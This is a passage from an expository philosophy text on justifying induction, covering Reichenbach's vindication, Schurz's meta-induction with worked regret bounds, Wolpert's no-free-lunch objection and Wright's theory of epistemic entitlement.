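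Other methods can find the limit too, so the lower left box is wrong. Take the rule "assume a frequency of zero for the first billion cases, and use the observed frequency after that". It reaches the same limit as Reichenbach's rule, but would be useless to anyone who will see fewer than a billion cases. Reichenbach preferred his own rule because it was simpler and, he thought, less risky. His proof doesn't support that preference, because it puts no restriction on what a method does over any finite number of cases.

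Formal learning theory, which extends Reichenbach's programme, narrows the choice by also counting how often an investigator must change their mind. Suppose a string either alternates forever or changes at some unknown point. An investigator who expects it to keep alternating changes their mind at most once. One who expects a change at the twentieth digit may have to change their mind twice, first to expecting endless alternation if that digit fits the pattern, and again if the pattern breaks later. This is a reason to prefer the hypothesis of unbroken alternation, but it depends on which possible worlds are being considered, and it doesn't make the alternation any more likely to continue.

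The lower right box is also doubtful, because a world where induction fails might still contain a reliable clairvoyant. Reichenbach answered that we would need induction to recognise the clairvoyant's success. That is plausible, but it only justifies using induction to judge methods, and the table was supposed to justify using it to predict events.

The table also leaves out the effort of trying. Reichenbach advised a fisherman in unknown waters to cast his net, since otherwise he will certainly catch nothing. But if casting takes 1 unit of effort and a catch is worth 10, he should cast only if the chance of a catch is above 10%. The vindication was meant to work without such a probability. Animals face the same problem when gathering information uses energy. Sometimes, though, no probability is needed. Wright describes a starving castaway who finds only unfamiliar fruit. Eating it can't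 turn out worse than starving, so he should eat, even with no evidence that it is safe.

### Weighting methods by their record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed the idea of induction about methods into a strategy called meta-induction. A meta-inductivist watches several prediction methods, which may include clairvoyance, and combines their predictions according to how well each has done.

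Copying whichever method has the best record is not good enough. Suppose one method always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the imitator copies the first when they are tied. If the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each method is right half the time, but the imitator is wrong every time. An agent that averages the two predictions would stay close to one half and lose only about half a point per round.

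Schurz uses results from machine learning to show that suitable averaging works in every possible world. In a standard version, each method starts with equal weight. If its total loss so far is *L*, its weight is proportional to

$$e^{-\eta L}$$

where η controls how strongly the agent reacts to the record. Suppose there are *m* methods and *T* rounds, the loss in each round is between 0 and 1, and the loss is convex, which means that an averaged prediction never loses more than the average of the individual losses. The agent's total loss can then exceed that of the best method by at most

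$$\frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The first term comes from not knowing at the start which method is best, and it shrinks if the agent reacts strongly. The second comes from reacting to luck, and it grows. An agent that knows *T* in advance can choose η to make the two equal, and dividing by *T* then gives

$$\text{average excess loss} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}$$

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the agent loses at most about 0.034 more per round than the best method, or 34 points in total. If the best method loses 0.20 per round on average, the agent loses at most about 0.234. With 1,000 methods, the limit on the extra loss rises only to about 0.059 per round, and with 10 methods and 100,000 rounds it falls to 0.0034.

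The proof makes no assumption about the world. It holds for coin tosses, for laws that change halfway through, and for an opponent who chooses each event after seeing how the agent assigns its weights. It improves considerably on Reichenbach's argument because it limits losses in a finite time and covers rivals to induction.

The guarantee is relative, however, so if every method does badly, the agent does too. It also covers only methods whose predictions the agent can see, and one whose predictions are hidden may do far better. Like the bound for the universal distribution, it limits the total loss but not the loss in any particular round. An embedded agent must also spend energy running the methods, perhaps ten times as much for ten as for one, and the formula leaves this out.

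Meta-induction also needs another step to support ordinary induction. Schurz argues that predicting events from past events has been much more successful than its rivals, so the meta-inductivist should now favour it. In the example with 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, suppose ordinary induction has lost 100 fewer points than each of the other nine methods. It then has about 780,000 times the weight of any other method, and the agent's next prediction will be almost exactly the inductive one.

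Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, and Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, both question this step. Sterkenburg objects that the argument justifies following ordinary induction only at the next step, and only if induction's lead is large enough that the meta-inductivist's prediction nearly matches induction's. If induction began to fail, the meta-inductivist would eventually drop it. Schurz replied in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023) that a much weaker match between the predictions is enough. Even so, he has justified only a policy of following whichever methods have predicted best so far, and the agent has to trust its memory of their record.

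### Wolpert's objection

Wolpert had argued that as many priors favour one method as favour its rival, and he applies this argument to meta-induction in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021). Schurz replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that counting all priors equally brings back the uniform prior over worlds. This is correct. For example, if we average over every way of dividing probability among the eight possible strings of three bits, each string gets one eighth because none has an advantage.

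Schurz adds that over an infinite sequence, this prior gives zero probability to all the worlds in which meta-induction does better than inferior methods, although there are infinitely many such worlds.

The theorem and the guarantee are compatible. Suppose that one of the agent's ten methods always predicts one half, and that the loss is the distance between the prediction and the bit that arrives. That method loses exactly 0.5 per round in every world, so the agent's average loss is never more than about 0.534. If another method predicts perfect alternation, the agent's average loss in the alternating world is at most 0.034. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that the agent's average loss over all worlds is exactly 0.5, so if it does much better than that in a few orderly worlds, it must do slightly worse in a great many disorderly ones. Schurz thinks this small disadvantage is worth accepting,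 and someone who does not know which kind of world they live in has good reason to agree.

Wolpert does not dispute Schurz's guarantee. He regards it as one of many "free lunches" that depend on how the errors of different algorithms are correlated, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem compares algorithms in isolation. He also accuses Schurz of favouring a prior that treats all frequencies as equally likely. For three bits, that prior gives each possible number of 1s a probability of 1/4, so after two 1s the chance of a third is 3/4. With a uniform prior over strings, it would be 1/2. Wolpert argues that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict the prior over frequencies. Schurz denies ever having favoured that prior, and his guarantee doesn't need it because the guarantee holds for each sequence separately.

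### Trust without evidence

The philosopher Crispin Wright thinks that people may be entitled to trust some things without evidence. In his half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), he gives the example of someone who counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. They take for granted that their eyes and memory are working and that no books are appearing or vanishing. They could check any of this, but each check would take something similar for granted. If every presupposition needed checking first, nobody could learn anything. Wright concludes that responsible inquiry cannot require this, and that we may trust such presuppositions unless we have a reason for doubt.

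He argues that the need to make decisions justifies trust in regularity. To choose between actions, an agent has to know what each would probably lead to, and that knowledge depends on regularities. Agents can't opt out of deciding, they have no reason to think that regularities are lacking, and they know of no better way to find them than induction. So they may trust that nature contains enough regularities to make induction worthwhile. Wright suggests that the same argument should cover trust in records of the past, because induction needs them.

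Trust has to be more than acting as if something were true. Suppose you doubt whether your only tape measure is accurate. You might use it anyway, but you could not reasonably believe the measurement while remaining undecided about the tape. Reichenbach's vindication seems compatible with complete pessimism about whether induction will work, which Wright at first thought was a serious defect. In 2014 he proposed repairing it by changing the rows of the table to "trust induction" and "do not trust induction". People can't usually decide to trust something, but Wright argues that the table can still show that the trust they already have is reasonable.

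Critics doubt that this makes the trust reasonable in the relevant sense. Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, examines several arguments that entitlement makes acceptance epistemically rational, meaning reasonable for someone trying to get at the truth, and concludes that none succeeds. Wesley Salmon had complained in 1966 that relying on unjustifiable postulates makes scientific method "a matter of faith". Wright admits that his approach limits the damage without refuting the sceptic, since he concedes that we have no evidence for what we trust.

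Wright also considers whether, if we trust without evidence that nature is regular, we might also be trusting tomorrow's weather forecast without evidence. He answers that the forecast can still rest on good evidence, but that we can't know that we know it will rain. Davies raised the opposite worry, which he called "alchemy", that evidence for a forecast might turn into evidence for the regularity the forecaster had presupposed. Wright's later view is that this may happen, but that it can never raise our confidence in the regularity above its starting point, just as measuring a table gives us no new reason to trust the tape measure.

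Entitlement could also permit too much. Wright rules out predicting horse races with dice, because ordinary evidence would soon discredit the method. He finds it harder to exclude beliefs that no evidence could test, such as a belief in wood spirits. Entitlement might even cover a Goodman-style expectation that present patterns will last until 2050 and then reverse. An agent with that expectation can still make decisions, so the need to decide is no reason to prefer ordinary induction.

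### Beliefs, policies and permissions

The approaches support different attitudes towards different amounts of regularity:

| Approach | What it licenses | Regularity concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-circular defence | Belief that induction will work, if it is in fact reliable | Lasting, in the areas where induction has a good record |
| Kant on causation | Belief that every event we experience has a cause | Global and lasting, but perhaps too complicated to discover |
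| Kant on nature's suitability | A policy of looking for a few simple principles | Global |
| Reichenbach's vindication | A policy of projecting observed frequencies | Lasting, if there is any to find |
| Schurz's meta-induction | A policy of weighting methods by their records | None assumed, but success depends on a good method being available |
| Wright's entitlement | Permission to trust induction and believe its results | Lasting, and enough for making decisions |

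The policies have the strongest support because they involve the weakest claims. Schurz can prove his guarantee, whereas van Cleve's belief is justified only if induction is reliable, and Wright's permission depends on a disputed view of rationality. But a policy is not always enough. An engineer designing a bridge to last a century needs to believe that steel will keep its strength, and meta-induction would only lower the weight of that prediction after it had failed.

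Wright's argument from decisions applies only to those decisions, so it doesn't support a belief that the same laws hold in distant galaxies. Kant's claim about causation does extend that far, but it doesn't imply that the laws are simple or that any particular pattern will continue. None of these approaches gives an agent a probability that its surroundings will still be regular next year, so the agent must still take that probability from its prior.
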